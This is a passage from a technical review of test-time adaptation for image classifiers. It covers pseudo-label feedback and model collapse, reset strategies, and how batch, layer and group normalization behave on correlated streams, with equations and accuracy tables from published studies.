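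$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \kappa^n\,\theta_0 + (1-\kappa)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa^{\,n-i}\,\theta^{\text{student}}_i$$

where $\theta_0$ are the source model's weights. The source model still has 37% of the weight after 1,000 steps but only 0.005% after 10,000.

The teacher is updated with the same formula as a running mean of statistics, which always lies between values that the images produced. But the teacher averages past versions of the student, and the student learns from the teacher, so the two can drift together without limit. Sójka and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which a worse teacher gives noisier labels, which make the student worse, and then the teacher as well.

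They tested the idea by freezing the teacher at the source weights and training the student with a simple objective, to match the teacher on altered versions of each image. On one pass through ImageNet-C, accuracy was 27.3% with a moving teacher and 28.8% with a fixed one. Over 20 passes it was 7.9% with the moving teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one, and on CCC it was 1.6% and 27.2%. The difference is small on the standard one-pass test, which explains why the problem went unnoticed.

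They then applied the change to four published methods on five long streams with two batch sizes. The versions with a moving teacher ended below the source model in 23 of the 40 cases, and those with a fixed teacher did so in five.

Fixing the teacher can lower accuracy. CoTTA, the 2022 method that introduced teachers to test-time adaptation, reached 52.8% accuracy over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, but 35.4% with a fixed teacher. A slower-moving teacher, with $\kappa=0.9999$, also beat the fixed one over 20 passes but was much less accurate than the fixed one over 100 passes. The best setting therefore depends on the length of the stream, which an operator rarely knows in advance.

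Freezing the teacher's weights removes the feedback through those weights, but errors in normalization remain because the teacher's BN layers still normalize with statistics from the current batch. As classes became more correlated on CIFAR10-C, accuracy fell for the fixed-teacher versions too, although they remained more accurate than the originals.

### Shrinking pseudo-label diversity

Collapse has a symptom that an operator can see without labels, since the model uses fewer and fewer classes. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, measure this with an effective number of classes,

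$$C_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_c \bar{p}_c\,\log\bar{p}_c\right)$$

where $\bar{p}_c$ is the average probability of class $c$ over a window of recent predictions. It equals 1,000 if the model uses 1,000 classes equally and 1 if it uses a single class. In their runs on ImageNet-C, the error tended to rise as this number fell.

That alone doesn't show which causes which, so they intervened. Their method, SCALAR, stores the last 1,024 predictions in a grid with one row per image and one column per class. It rescales the columns so every class has the same total, then the rows so each image's probabilities again sum to one, and repeats this five times. The model then trains partly on these balanced targets.

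Adding SCALAR to Tent on a ResNet-50 with BN layers reduced error on the standard ImageNet-C stream only from 67.5% to 66.5% at Tent's best learning rate. At a learning rate 600 times higher, Tent collapsed in all three runs with 95.9% error. SCALAR reduced this to 69.8%, and reduced error on clean images after the stream from 99.6% to 43.3%. Balancing the targets therefore prevents collapse, at least when extreme learning rates cause it. The small gain at the normal rate suggests that class imbalance limits Tent much less when the learning rate suits the stream.

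Equal class totals are the wrong target when the stream contains few classes. Amar and Lindenbaum tested this with a stream containing 50 of 1,000 classes, repeated five times, on a vision transformer, whose layer norm uses no batch statistics. At a cautious learning rate, EATA had 44.2% error on the fifth pass. SCALAR raised this to 48.7% when it targeted equal class totals and lowered it to 42.6% when it targeted the true class shares. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with a different technique that pushes each batch toward uniform predictions. At its stronger setting, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48.9% on a shuffled stream and 27.7% on a correlated one.

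### Resetting part of the network

A blunter remedy is to restore the source parameters periodically. RDumb, a 2023 method by Ori Press and colleagues, does this every 1,000 steps. *RDumb++* (2026) criticizes the fixed schedule because a reset can come too early, which discards useful learning, or too late, after the model has collapsed.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, instead use the model's predictions to decide when to reset. They average the raw class scores over a batch, convert the averages to probabilities, and measure how concentrated these are. They reset the model when the concentration exceeds its own running average. This measure tracked accuracy closely on the hardest CCC streams (correlation 0.88). Each reset starts at the output end of the network and extends further back when the excess is larger. An added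 loss term pulls important parameters toward their accumulated past values, which restores some of the lost learning.

On the hardest CCC streams, accuracy was 1.3% for the unadapted ResNet-50, 12.5% for ROID, 15.4% for ROID with RDumb's fixed resets, and 22.2% for the selective method. In a separate test on one set of streams, the full method reached 21.4%. Replacing the trigger with a fixed interval lowered this to 17.2%, and resetting all layers each time lowered it to 16.0%, so when to reset and which layers to reset matter about equally.

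Lim and colleagues start resetting from the output because earlier research found that label noise corrupts the last layers first. Skewed batches also distort the statistics of late layers most, as the 2024 experiments on one-class batches showed. Both problems affect the same layers, so the reset results don't show which one is responsible.

Their test on a correlated ImageNet-C stream is weaker than it looks, because the stream was probably only mildly correlated. With $\delta=0.1$, the method reached 49.1% accuracy, against 49.5% on a shuffled stream, but plain ROID also lost only 0.3 points. In the 2023 experiments on ImageNet-C with the same nominal $\delta$, Tent's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 12.1%.

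A concentration measure also can't distinguish a collapsing model from a batch that really contains one class. Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold to trigger more resets in models that were adapting well, and accuracy improved. They conclude that interrupting biased updates helps even when the model isn't collapsing.

### Links tested by intervention and links inferred

Researchers have changed one link at a time in several parts of the loop, with different degrees of control.

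| Link | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed batches cause wrong statistics and wrong predictions | Tested | The same images in a different order, with no learning |
| Wrong statistics make gradient steps harmful | Tested on short streams | Zhao and colleagues replaced the statistics and kept the stream |
| Wrong pseudo-labels damage the parameters, which produce worse pseudo-labels | Tested | Sójka and colleagues froze the teacher, and Amar and Lindenbaum balanced the targets |
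| Parameter changes make a deeper layer's statistics wrong | Tested for stored statistics | The 2023 fine-tuning experiment by Zhang and colleagues |
| Parameters absorb the bias of skewed statistics and keep it | Inferred | The algebra, and Tent's failure to recover on easier images |
| Wrong statistics speed up collapse over a long stream | Inferred | Separate results from short correlated streams and long shuffled ones |

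To test directly whether the parameters retain the effects of a biased stream, one could adapt a model on a long run of one class, then freeze $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and measure the error on balanced batches with correct statistics. Comparing each layer's adapted parameters with $\gamma s/\sigma$ and $\beta+\gamma(m-\mu)/\sigma$, computed from the original $\gamma$ and $\beta$, would show whether they compensate for the bias or drift in some other direction. To find out whether wrong statistics speed up collapse, one would have to run the same 20-pass stream in shuffled and correlated order, with and without renormalized statistics, long enough for Tent to collapse in the shuffled case.

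## Batch norm compared with layer norm and group norm

Layer norm (LN) and group norm (GN) compute their statistics within one image, so a skewed or mixed batch cannot distort them. However, Tent still trains a network with these layers on its own predictions, and the network can collapse.

### Which values each layer averages

Write $x_{nchw}$ for the value in image $n$, channel $c$, row $h$ and column $w$. LN and GN normalize and then scale and shift each channel in the same way as BN. The three layers differ in which values share a mean:

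$$\text{BN:}\quad \mu_c = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} x_{nchw}$$

$$\text{LN:}\quad \mu_n = \frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{c,h,w} x_{nchw}$$

$$\text{GN:}\quad \mu_{nG} = \frac{1}{|G|HW}\sum_{c\in G}\sum_{h,w} x_{nchw}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the batch, $C$ the number of channels, and $G$ a group of $|G|$ channels. Each variance averages the squared deviations over the same values as its mean. Jimmy Ba and colleagues proposed LN in 2016, and Yuxin Wu and Kaiming He proposed GN in 2018.

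A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of $C$ numbers. Its LN layers average over only those $C$ numbers, separately for each patch.

| Layer | Has one mean and variance for each | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| BN | channel | images, rows, columns |
| LN, whole image | image | channels, rows, columns |
| LN in a ViT | image and patch | channels |
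| GN | image and group of channels | channels in the group, rows, columns |

Layer norm and group norm store no means or variances, so they have no running average to go out of date. As long as the weights stay fixed, an image gets the same output whichever images arrive with it.

GN and LN, however, cancel a shift only when it is the same across the channels they average. Suppose fog adds 1 to every value in one channel and 3 to every value in another, and the two channels form a group. GN subtracts the group's average shift of 2, which leaves errors of −1 and +1. BN with test-batch statistics would remove both shifts. GN and LN also have no stored statistics that could be refreshed to correct the remaining errors.

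Layer norm and group norm don't use batch statistics, so adapting a network that uses them means changing something else. Tent changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so the feedback loop between wrong predictions and damaged parameters remains.

### The 2023 comparison of three networks

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, compared three models on ImageNet-C, varying one property of the stream at a time: a ResNet-50 with BN, a ResNet-50 with GN and a ViT-Base with LN.

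- **Batch size.** They ran Tent with batches of 1 to 64 images, scaling the learning rate with the batch size.
- **Mixed corruptions.** They pooled all 15 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images.
- **Label imbalance.** They divided the stream into 1,000 steps of 100 images and made a different class the most common one at each step. The imbalance ratio compares the probability of that class with the probability of any other. At a ratio of 1, all classes are equally likely. At 1,000, the favored class supplies about half of the images, and at infinity the stream is sorted by class.

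With BN, Tent's accuracy fell steeply for batches smaller than eight and as the imbalance ratio rose. At severity 3, the GN and LN networks were stable in both tests. The table gives accuracy for the most extreme settings, with batches of 64 except in the single-image rows.

| Stream | Network | Unadapted, severity 5 | Tent, severity 5 | Unadapted, severity 3 | Tent, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
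| Sorted by class | ResNet50-BN | 18.0% | 2.1% | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| Sorted by class | ResNet50-GN | 30.6% | 22.0% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| Sorted by class | ViT-LN | 29.9% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 69.5% |
| Single images | ResNet50-BN | 18.0% | 0.1% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Single images | ResNet50-GN | 30.6% | 21.5% | 54.0% | 55.2% |
| Single images | ViT-LN | 29.9% | 47.7% | 53.8% | 69.2% |
| 15 mixed corruptions | ResNet50-BN | 18.0% | 2.3% | 39.7% | 41.1% |
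| 15 mixed corruptions | ResNet50-GN | 30.6% | 13.4% | 54.0% | 33.1% |
| 15 mixed corruptions | ViT-LN | 29.9% | 16.5% | 53.8% | 70.2% |

BN loses nearly all its accuracy on the sorted stream at both severities. Most of that loss probably comes from the normalization statistics, since Gong and colleagues found the same error on class-sorted ImageNet-C with and without Tent's gradient steps.

The single-image result shows that normalizing each image independently of the others is not enough to preserve accuracy. With one image in the batch, BN averages over the positions of one channel in that image, exactly as GN would with one channel per group, but accuracy is at chance. The network never trained with this normalization, which erases each channel's average level in the image, and the later layers depend on that level.

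The same pattern holds for natural shifts. On ImageNet-R sorted by class, Tent lowered the BN network's accuracy from 36.2% to 6.6%, but slightly raised the accuracy of the GN network (40.8% to 41.7%) and the ViT (43.1% to 45.2%).

The results on the mixed stream are less clear. Mixing corruptions cannot distort the statistics of GN or LN, but Tent still made both networks much worse at severity 5. Niu and colleagues attribute the collapse to long-running entropy minimization. The mixed run has 15 times as many updates as a run on one corruption. At severity 3, BN gained slightly while GN lost 21 points.

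Niu and colleagues also tried larger batches for the BN network on the mixed stream at severity 5. Accuracy rose from 2.3% with batches of 64 to 16.4% with batches of 1,024, still below the unadapted model's 18.0%. Adapting to each corruption separately gave 42.6%. They attribute the improvement from larger batches to more accurate statistics. But the learning rate stayed the same while the number of updates fell from about 11,700 to 730, so the model also had fewer updates in which to collapse.

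### Where the GN and LN networks fail

The strongest evidence against GN comes from a simple test stream of images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, with balanced labels in random order and batches of 64. On this stream, Tent worked well on the BN ResNet but left the GN ResNet less accurate than without adaptation.

Averages over corruptions also hide many failures, which the next table counts for the class-sorted stream at severity 5. The table includes ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with LN that Niu and colleagues tested separately. All figures are accuracy.

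| Network | Unadapted | Tent | Corruptions where Tent helped | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-BN | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0 of 15 | brightness, 59.0% to 5.0% |
| ResNet50-GN | 30.6% | 22.0% | 4 of 15 | fog, 33.6% to 1.8% |
| ConvNeXt-LN | 47.7% | 29.4% | 4 of 15 | frost, 58.3% to 5.3% |
| ViT-LN | 29.9% | 47.3% | 12 of 15 | frost, 26.3% to 12.0% |

The ViT failed on shot noise, snow and frost but gained 19 to 29 points on the other 12 corruptions. ConvNeXt also uses LN, but its results look like those of the GN ResNet, so LN alone doesn't explain the ViT's gains.

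Test-time training, a 2020 method by Yu Sun and colleagues, turns each test image by a random multiple of 90 degrees and trains the network to predict the rotation. The correct answer is always known, so the method needs no pseudo-labels. On single images with severe Gaussian noise, the GN ResNet had 18.0% accuracy without adaptation, 2.5% with Tent and 40.9% with test-time training. Updating a GN network during use is therefore not harmful in itself, which suggests that accuracy fell with Tent because it relies on its own predictions.

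Test-time training also needed 20 altered copies of each test image and an extra output branch, which Niu and colleagues trained for ten epochs on the original ImageNet images. It took 3,600 seconds to process 50,000 images, while Tent took 110. Its results on the ViT varied widely between runs.

### Large gradients and the SAR remedy

Niu and colleagues recorded the GN ResNet's predictions and gradients on shuffled images with Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the model began to collapse after about 120 batches, assigning more and more images to one class. The gradient grew sharply during the collapse and then fell almost to zero, which makes sense because a model that is certain of one class has no entropy left to reduce. At severity 3, the gradient stayed in a stable range and the model kept working. They concluded that a few noisy images with very large gradients push the model into collapse.

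Their remedy, SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization), has three parts. The first skips every image whose prediction entropy exceeds $0.4\ln 1000 \approx 2.76$ (the maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.91). Entropy is easier to threshold than gradient size, whose scale differs between networks and corruptions. On severe Gaussian noise, only about a quarter of the images passed this filter.

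Some confident images also have large gradients, so SAR looks for parameters at which a sudden change does little damage. Instead of the entropy $E(\theta)$ at the current parameters, it minimizes the worst value nearby:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} E(\theta+\epsilon), \qquad \hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla E(\theta)}{\|\nabla E(\theta)\|}$$

SAR computes the gradient of the entropy, moves the parameters a distance $\rho=0.05$ in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, and computes the gradient again there. It then uses this second gradient to update the original parameters.

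Finally, SAR resets the model to its source parameters when a moving average of the entropy falls below 0.2, since a collapsed model gives near-certain predictions for every input. It also leaves the deepest layers unchanged. Because SAR skips most images, it took only 115 seconds on a set of 50,000.

The table shows accuracy on class-sorted images at severity 5 as Niu and colleagues added the parts one by one.

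| Method | ResNet50-GN | ViT-LN |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With the entropy filter | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With sharpness-aware steps as well | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With resets as well | 37.0% | 58.2% |

The resets mattered only for the ViT on snow and frost, where they raised accuracy from about 20% to nearly 50%. The GN network still had failures. In the main runs, SAR's accuracy on elastic distortion was 7.1%, compared with 18.7% for the unadapted network.

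These results show that the remedy works, but they support the explanation less strongly. Large gradients accompany collapse in the measurements, but they could be a symptom of it. Niu and colleagues also tried capping the gradients directly, on a ViT with class-sorted shot noise. Caps tight enough to prevent collapse left almost no gain over the unadapted model, and with looser caps the adapted model collapsed. The 2025 extension, *Adapt in the Wild*, describes a continual rise in gradient size before collapse, which points more to a gradual build-up than to a few disastrous images.

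### How well the networks match

Several differences between the networks could affect the comparison. The ViT has a different architecture from the ResNets and was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection. Tent's learning rate was also four times as high on the ViT.

The two ResNets are the closest match because they share an architecture. But Niu and colleagues took their weights from different software libraries, and the GN version starts 12.6 points ahead on the corrupted images, so its training probably differed too. The experiments therefore don't show how much accuracy a BN network would gain from being trained with GN instead.

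These confounds don't affect BN's dependence on the rest of the batch, which follows from its formula. They also don't explain the drop from 18.0% to 2.1%, because both figures come from the same BN network. They matter most for the claim that LN suits Tent better than GN does, and the ConvNeXt results already cast doubt on that claim.

### Feature penalties in the 2025 extension

*Adapt in the Wild* traces collapse to the features that feed the final classifier. One of its two measures, inequity, takes the average feature over a batch and checks how the classifier labels it:

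$$I = \ln K + \sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $p_c$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $c$ for the average feature. $I$ is 0 when all classes have equal probability and $\ln K$ when one class has all of it. The other measure, redundancy, is the sum of the squared correlations between different feature dimensions.

On the GN ResNet with severe noise, inequity grew faster and faster early in the run, before the collapse, while redundancy was level and then jumped. Inequity and redundancy both stayed stable at severity 3.

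The extended method, SAR², adds both measures to the loss as penalties. It computes them on one average feature per predicted class and uses stored running averages for classes missing from the batch. It therefore doesn't penalize a long run of cat images as a bias toward cats, as it would if it balanced the predictions within each batch. The table gives accuracy at severity 5.

| Stream | Network | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
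|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by class | ResNet50-GN | 22.0% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Sorted by class | ViT-LN | 47.3% | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| Single images | ResNet50-GN | 21.5% | 34.5% | 53.8% |
| Single images | ViT-LN | 47.7% | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| 15 mixed corruptions | ResNet50-GN | 13.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| 15 mixed corruptions | ViT-LN | 16.5% | 57.1% | 61.2% |

SAR² roughly doubles SAR's computing time. Its advantage over SAR is largest on the GN network, which collapses most easily. When the GN network ran through all 15 corruptions in class order without a reset between them, SAR reached 27.4% accuracy and SAR² 49.3%.

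### Single images and long streams in 2026

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, tested adaptation on one image at a time, with ten random orders per setting. They ran each stream shuffled and in single-class blocks, with and without a reset before each corruption. The table gives mean accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. OriTTA is their method, and EATA ran without its usual safeguard against forgetting.

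| Network | Resets | Order | Tent | EATA | SAR | OriTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-GN | yes | shuffled | 24.1% | 38.2% | 35.9% | 49.6% |
| ResNet50-GN | yes | class blocks | 24.9% | 30.8% | 35.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet50-GN | no | shuffled | 1.3% | 27.3% | 12.7% | 40.8% |
| ResNet50-GN | no | class blocks | 1.7% | 7.6% | 21.6% | 42.0% |
| ViT-LN | yes | shuffled | 51.0% | 62.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
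| ViT-LN | yes | class blocks | 51.1% | 45.6% | 44.6% | 66.2% |
| ViT-LN | no | shuffled | 47.9% | 59.9% | 59.2% | 62.9% |
| ViT-LN | no | class blocks | 48.9% | 9.1% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Class order hardly changed Tent's accuracy on either network. In the 2022 CIFAR10-C experiments, reordering the same images had quadrupled Tent's error on the BN network. This difference is good evidence that the sensitivity to order came mainly from the batch-norm statistics.

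But class order still hurt other methods. With resets, SAR lost 13 points on the ViT when classes arrived in blocks, and EATA lost 17. EATA skips images that resemble earlier ones, so it probably learns from few images during a long run of one class. SAR has no such rule, so its drop suggests that learning from one class at a time causes harm even when the statistics are sound.

Stream length mattered far more for the GN ResNet than for the ViT. Without resets, Tent's accuracy fell to 1.3% on the ResNet but stayed at 47.9% on the ViT. Even with resets, the GN results can depend on the order of the test data. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test with 100 random orders, and Tent ended below 5% accuracy every time. Three newer entropy-based methods ended below 5% in 33, 62 and 66 of the runs, while SAR and OriTTA never did.

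OriTTA computes a fixed ideal point for each class before any test image arrives. For each class, it generates an image that the source model classifies with high confidence. From these images and the classifier's weights, it finds a central point where the class scores are nearly equal, and it places each class's ideal point at a set distance from that center. At test time, it updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$ on an image only if the image's features lie near the ideal point of its predicted class, and the update pulls the features closer to that class's direction.

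OriTTA also keeps one recent image for each predicted class. About every 30 images, it makes a further update that pulls the features of up to 20 stored images toward their ideal points, which limits drift on classes that the stream currently lacks. Every 200 images, it reclassifies all the stored images and restores the source parameters if more than a quarter of them fall in a single class. Because the stored images cover all classes, a long run of one class in the stream doesn't cause an unnecessary reset, as it could with the concentration trigger that Lim and colleagues used.

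The detector also helps other methods. Replacing SAR's reset rule with it raised SAR's accuracy on the GN network from 21.6% to 38.5% on the long class-blocked stream. The original rule had triggered about nine thousand resets per run, because the code restored the model saved at the start of the current corruption, and that model was already damaged.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also works with single images and no reset between corruptions. Its method, SEGA, blanks out about 10% and then 20% of each image and measures how much the prediction entropy changes. It skips the least sensitive fifth of images and restores the source parameters when the running average of sensitivity exceeds seven times its lowest value so far.

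On a ViT-B/16 and a stream of 75,000 ImageNet-C images, the mean error was 55.8% without adaptation, 43.8% with Tent, 46.1% with SAR and 37.1% with SEGA. SAR did well on most corruptions but had 82.0% error on fog and 99.6% on low contrast, compared with 57.7% and 91.4% for the unadapted model. SEGA without its filter and resets had 62.2% error, worse than no adaptation. Restoring only the resets reduced the error to 37.7%, so nearly all of the stability comes from them.

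The unadapted ViT-B/16 had 55.8% error in these experiments and 70.1% in the 2023 comparison. The 2026 stream used only a tenth of the images, but a gap that large probably means the weights differ, which again makes it hard to attribute a result to the normalization layer alone.

### Whether the BN disadvantage persists

The newer work has not repeated the 2023 comparison. *Adapt in the Wild* reprints the old BN results and tests its new method on the GN ResNet and the ViT. Doloriel and colleagues report their main results on the ViT. Hwang and colleagues used BN networks for CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, and GN and LN networks for ImageNet-C, so they did not compare BN with GN or LN on the same benchmark.

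Their BN results are still informative because they kept the source statistics and adapted only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. With fixed statistics, a BN layer normalizes each image independently of the others in the batch, as LN and GN do. Tent still failed on shuffled CIFAR100-C without resets, with an accuracy of 1.2% (chance is 1%), while OriTTA reached 58.8%. Freezing BN's statistics therefore removes the disadvantage that comes from other images in the batch, but not the danger from pseudo-labels.

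On well-shuffled streams, freezing the statistics loses the benefit of refreshing them on test batches. With resets, OriTTA reached 73.4% accuracy on shuffled CIFAR10-C, while Sójka and colleagues reached 79.1% by only refreshing the statistics on batches of 64. When classes arrived in blocks, OriTTA still reached 69.0%. Test-batch statistics gave only 24.0% on the correlated stream that Tomar and colleagues used.

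## Correcting the statistics without using predicted labels

Test-batch statistics let a BN network correct for fog and noise, but skewed batches distort them. Source statistics avoid that distortion but leave fog and noise uncorrected. Several methods try to avoid both problems. The ones described here estimate the statistics without predicting any image's class, so a wrong prediction cannot directly distort the estimate.

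### Blending source and test-batch statistics

The simplest method normalizes with a weighted average of the source mean $\mu_s$ and the test-batch mean $\mu_t$,

$$\bar\mu = w\,\mu_s + (1-w)\,\mu_t$$

and blends the variances with the same weights. The 2020 blend of Schneider and colleagues corresponds to $w=N_s/(N_s+n)$ for a batch of $n$ images. α-BN, a 2021 method by Fuming You and colleagues, fixes the weight in advance.

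The 2020 formula treats every image as independent. With $N_s=16$, it gives the source statistics 20% of the weight for a batch of 64. But 64 images of one class can carry as little information as two independent images, as in the two-class example, and with $n=2$ the same formula gives the source 89%. The right weight therefore depends on how correlated the stream is, which a deployed system usually doesn't know.

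Suppose the source mean is 0, fog adds $b$ to the channel, and the batch's class mix moves its mean by another $d$. The layer should subtract $b$, but the blend subtracts $(1-w)(b+d)$, so it is off by $(1-w)d-wb$. Raising $w$ removes more of the class skew but leaves more of the fog. The table gives the error in the two-class example, where half of the one-class batches contain only A and the other half only B.

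| Weight on the source, $w$ | Shuffled, fog adds 2 | One-class batches, fog adds 2 | One-class batches, no fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (test batch only) | 15.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 | 26.1% | 37.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.75 | 34.9% | 39.3% | 22.7% |
| 1 (source only) | 42.1% | 42.1% | 15.9% |

When fog and class skew occur together, an equal blend of source and test-batch statistics has lower error than either alone. On the shuffled stream, however, its error is 10 points higher than that of test-batch statistics, and without fog its error is nearly twice the source model's.

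### A separate weight for each channel

A single weight treats a channel that responds to haze in the same way as one that responds to whiskers. TTN, a 2023 method by Hyesu Lim and colleagues, gives each channel $c$ its own weight $w_c$. Its variance also includes the spread between the two means, the term that a running average of batch variances leaves out:

$$\bar\sigma_c^2 = w_c\,\sigma_{s,c}^2 + (1-w_c)\,\sigma_{t,c}^2 + w_c(1-w_c)\,(\mu_{s,c}-\mu_{t,c})^2$$

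TTN learns the weights after training and before deployment, using labelled training images and altered copies of them. It gives the test batch more weight in channels that react strongly to the alterations. Tomar and colleagues note that the need for source data departs slightly from the usual rules of test-time adaptation. The method assumes that the simulated alterations affect the same channels as the real shift. A channel that responds to both fog and class still gets an intermediate weight.

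Vianna and colleagues' 2024 channel-selective normalization in effect sets each $w_c$ to 0 or 1. It uses training data to find channels whose statistics depend strongly on the class, keeps the source statistics for those channels, and updates the rest. The method builds on their finding that skewed batches do the most harm in the late layers. The drawback is that the protected channels are never corrected for fog, even on an i.i.d. stream where every batch is balanced.

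### Instance-aware BN

A blend still lets the other images in the batch affect each prediction. The instance-aware BN layer in NOTE, the 2022 method of Gong and colleagues, removes this influence by comparing the source statistics with those of one image. Let $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of a channel over the $L$ positions of that image. The layer normalizes with

$$\mu = \mu_s + \psi\!\left(\tilde\mu-\mu_s;\; k\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{L}}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_s^2 + \psi\!\left(\tilde\sigma^2-\sigma_s^2;\; k\,\sigma_s^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{L-1}}\right)$$

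where $\psi$ shrinks a difference toward zero by a threshold $\lambda$, and a difference smaller than the threshold becomes zero:

$$\psi(x;\lambda) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max\left(|x|-\lambda,\;0\right)$$

The multiplier $k$ is called α in the NOTE paper and is unrelated to the α of a running average. At $k=0$, the layer always uses the image's own statistics, which is instance normalization. At $k=\infty$, it always uses the source statistics, as ordinary frozen BN does. All the NOTE experiments use $k=4$.

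For a channel with source mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on an 8×8 grid, the threshold for the mean is $4/\sqrt{64}=0.5$. The layer normalizes an image with mean 0.3 using the source mean, and an image with mean 2 using a mean of 1.5. A correction therefore always stops short of the image's own value by the threshold.

The threshold also rises as the grid shrinks. For the mean, it is 0.125 standard deviations on a 32×32 grid and one standard deviation on a 4×4 grid, so the layer corrects early features much more readily than late ones. On grids of 32 positions or fewer, the threshold for the variance exceeds $\sigma_s^2$. The rule can then raise the variance but not lower it, so it does not correct the scale when a shift reduces contrast in the late layers.

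The thresholds come from the assumption that the $L$ values are independent draws from the source distribution. Neighboring positions in an image are far from independent, and images differ from one another, so image means vary more than the formula allows even on clean data. The layer will therefore alter the statistics of many ordinary images. This may be why it matters that NOTE trains with instance-aware BN in place of BN, so that the weights adjust to these corrections. Someone who has only a trained BN network cannot use the layer as its designers intended.

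In the 2022 experiments, the layer alone reduced the error from 42.3% to 24.6% on CIFAR10-C and from 66.6% to 54.5% on CIFAR100-C. These errors are the same on shuffled and correlated streams because the layer processes each image separately. On shuffled streams, test-batch statistics did better, with errors of 21.6% and 46.6%. The layer's insensitivity to class order therefore came with an error 3.0 points higher on CIFAR10-C and 7.9 points higher on CIFAR100-C.

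The threshold in instance-aware BN appears to help. Plain instance normalization had 52.5% error on correlated CIFAR100-C, compared with 47.0% for instance-aware BN, when both used the same memory of test images to update the network.

### UnMix-TNS

One image provides little evidence about a domain, and a batch from a non-i.i.d. stream provides evidence skewed by class. UnMix-TNS (Tomar et al., 2024) accumulates evidence over the stream in $K$ separate sets of running statistics, called components. Similar images update the same component, so a long run of cat images should change the component that represents cat-like features and leave the others unchanged.

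The components start from the source statistics. Each gets the source mean plus random noise, and each gets a variance smaller than the source's:

$$\mu_k = \mu_s + \sigma_s\sqrt{\frac{qK}{K-1}}\;\zeta_k, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = (1-q)\,\sigma_s^2, \qquad \zeta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The setting $q=0.5$ puts half of the source variance between components and half within them, so that together they reproduce the source statistics on average. (The pseudocode printed with the paper multiplies the source mean by the noise instead of adding scaled noise to it, which would give an average of zero. Anyone who reimplements the layer should follow the formula.)

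For a test image, the layer computes the image's own mean in every channel and measures the cosine similarity $s_k$ between this list of means and that of each component. A softmax turns the similarities into assignment probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau=0.07$, a component whose similarity is 0.1 higher gets about four times the probability. The layer then mixes the image's statistics into each component in proportion to $p_k$, and averages the components:

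$$\hat\mu_k = (1-p_k)\,\mu_k + p_k\,\tilde\mu, \qquad \hat\sigma_k^2 = (1-p_k)\,\sigma_k^2 + p_k\,\tilde\sigma^2$$

$$\bar\mu = \frac1K\sum_k \hat\mu_k, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \frac1K\sum_k\hat\sigma_k^2 + \frac1K\sum_k\left(\hat\mu_k-\bar\mu\right)^2$$

The last term is the spread between components. It substitutes for the between-class variance that a one-class batch lacks, so the standard deviation doesn't shrink when the stream stays on one class.

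Because the probabilities add up to one, the image's own mean has a total weight of exactly $1/K$ in $\bar\mu$, or about 6% with the usual 16 components. Nearly all of the correction for fog must therefore come from updating the stored components. After each batch of $B$ images, every component moves toward the images assigned to it:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \mu_k + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_b p_{b,k}\left(\tilde\mu_b-\mu_k\right)$$

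The variances follow the same rule. The step size $\lambda$ is 0.1 for batches of 64 and smaller for smaller batches.

In the two-class example, suppose $K=2$, the components have settled at the class means +1 and −1, and each image is assigned to the correct component. Ignoring the image's own contribution, the layer's mean is 0 and its variance is 2. These are the correct values, and they don't change during a run of class A, however long. A plain running average would drift to 1.

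If fog that adds 1 arrives during the run, the A component moves to +2, but the B component stays at −1 because no B images arrive to update it. The mean becomes 0.5 instead of the correct 1, so the layer corrects only half of the fog's shift. The variance rises too high, to 3.25. Both errors last until B images return.

As this example shows, Tomar and colleagues' proof that the bias disappears over time depends on its assumptions. The features must be an equal mixture of $K$ bell curves, and each component's estimate must approach the true mean of its own curve. A component that never receives images doesn't improve, and one assigned the wrong images approaches the wrong value.

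### The 2024 comparison on correlated streams

Tomar and colleagues tested these layers on correlated streams with one domain at a time. The table gives the mean error over CIFAR10-C, CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C at severity 5, over the DomainNet-126 transfers, and over the clean images of CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. Robust BN is the plain running average described earlier.

| Normalization | Corrupted images | DomainNet-126 | Clean CIFAR images |
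|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 57.3% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| Test-batch statistics | 80.3% | 87.5% | 74.4% |
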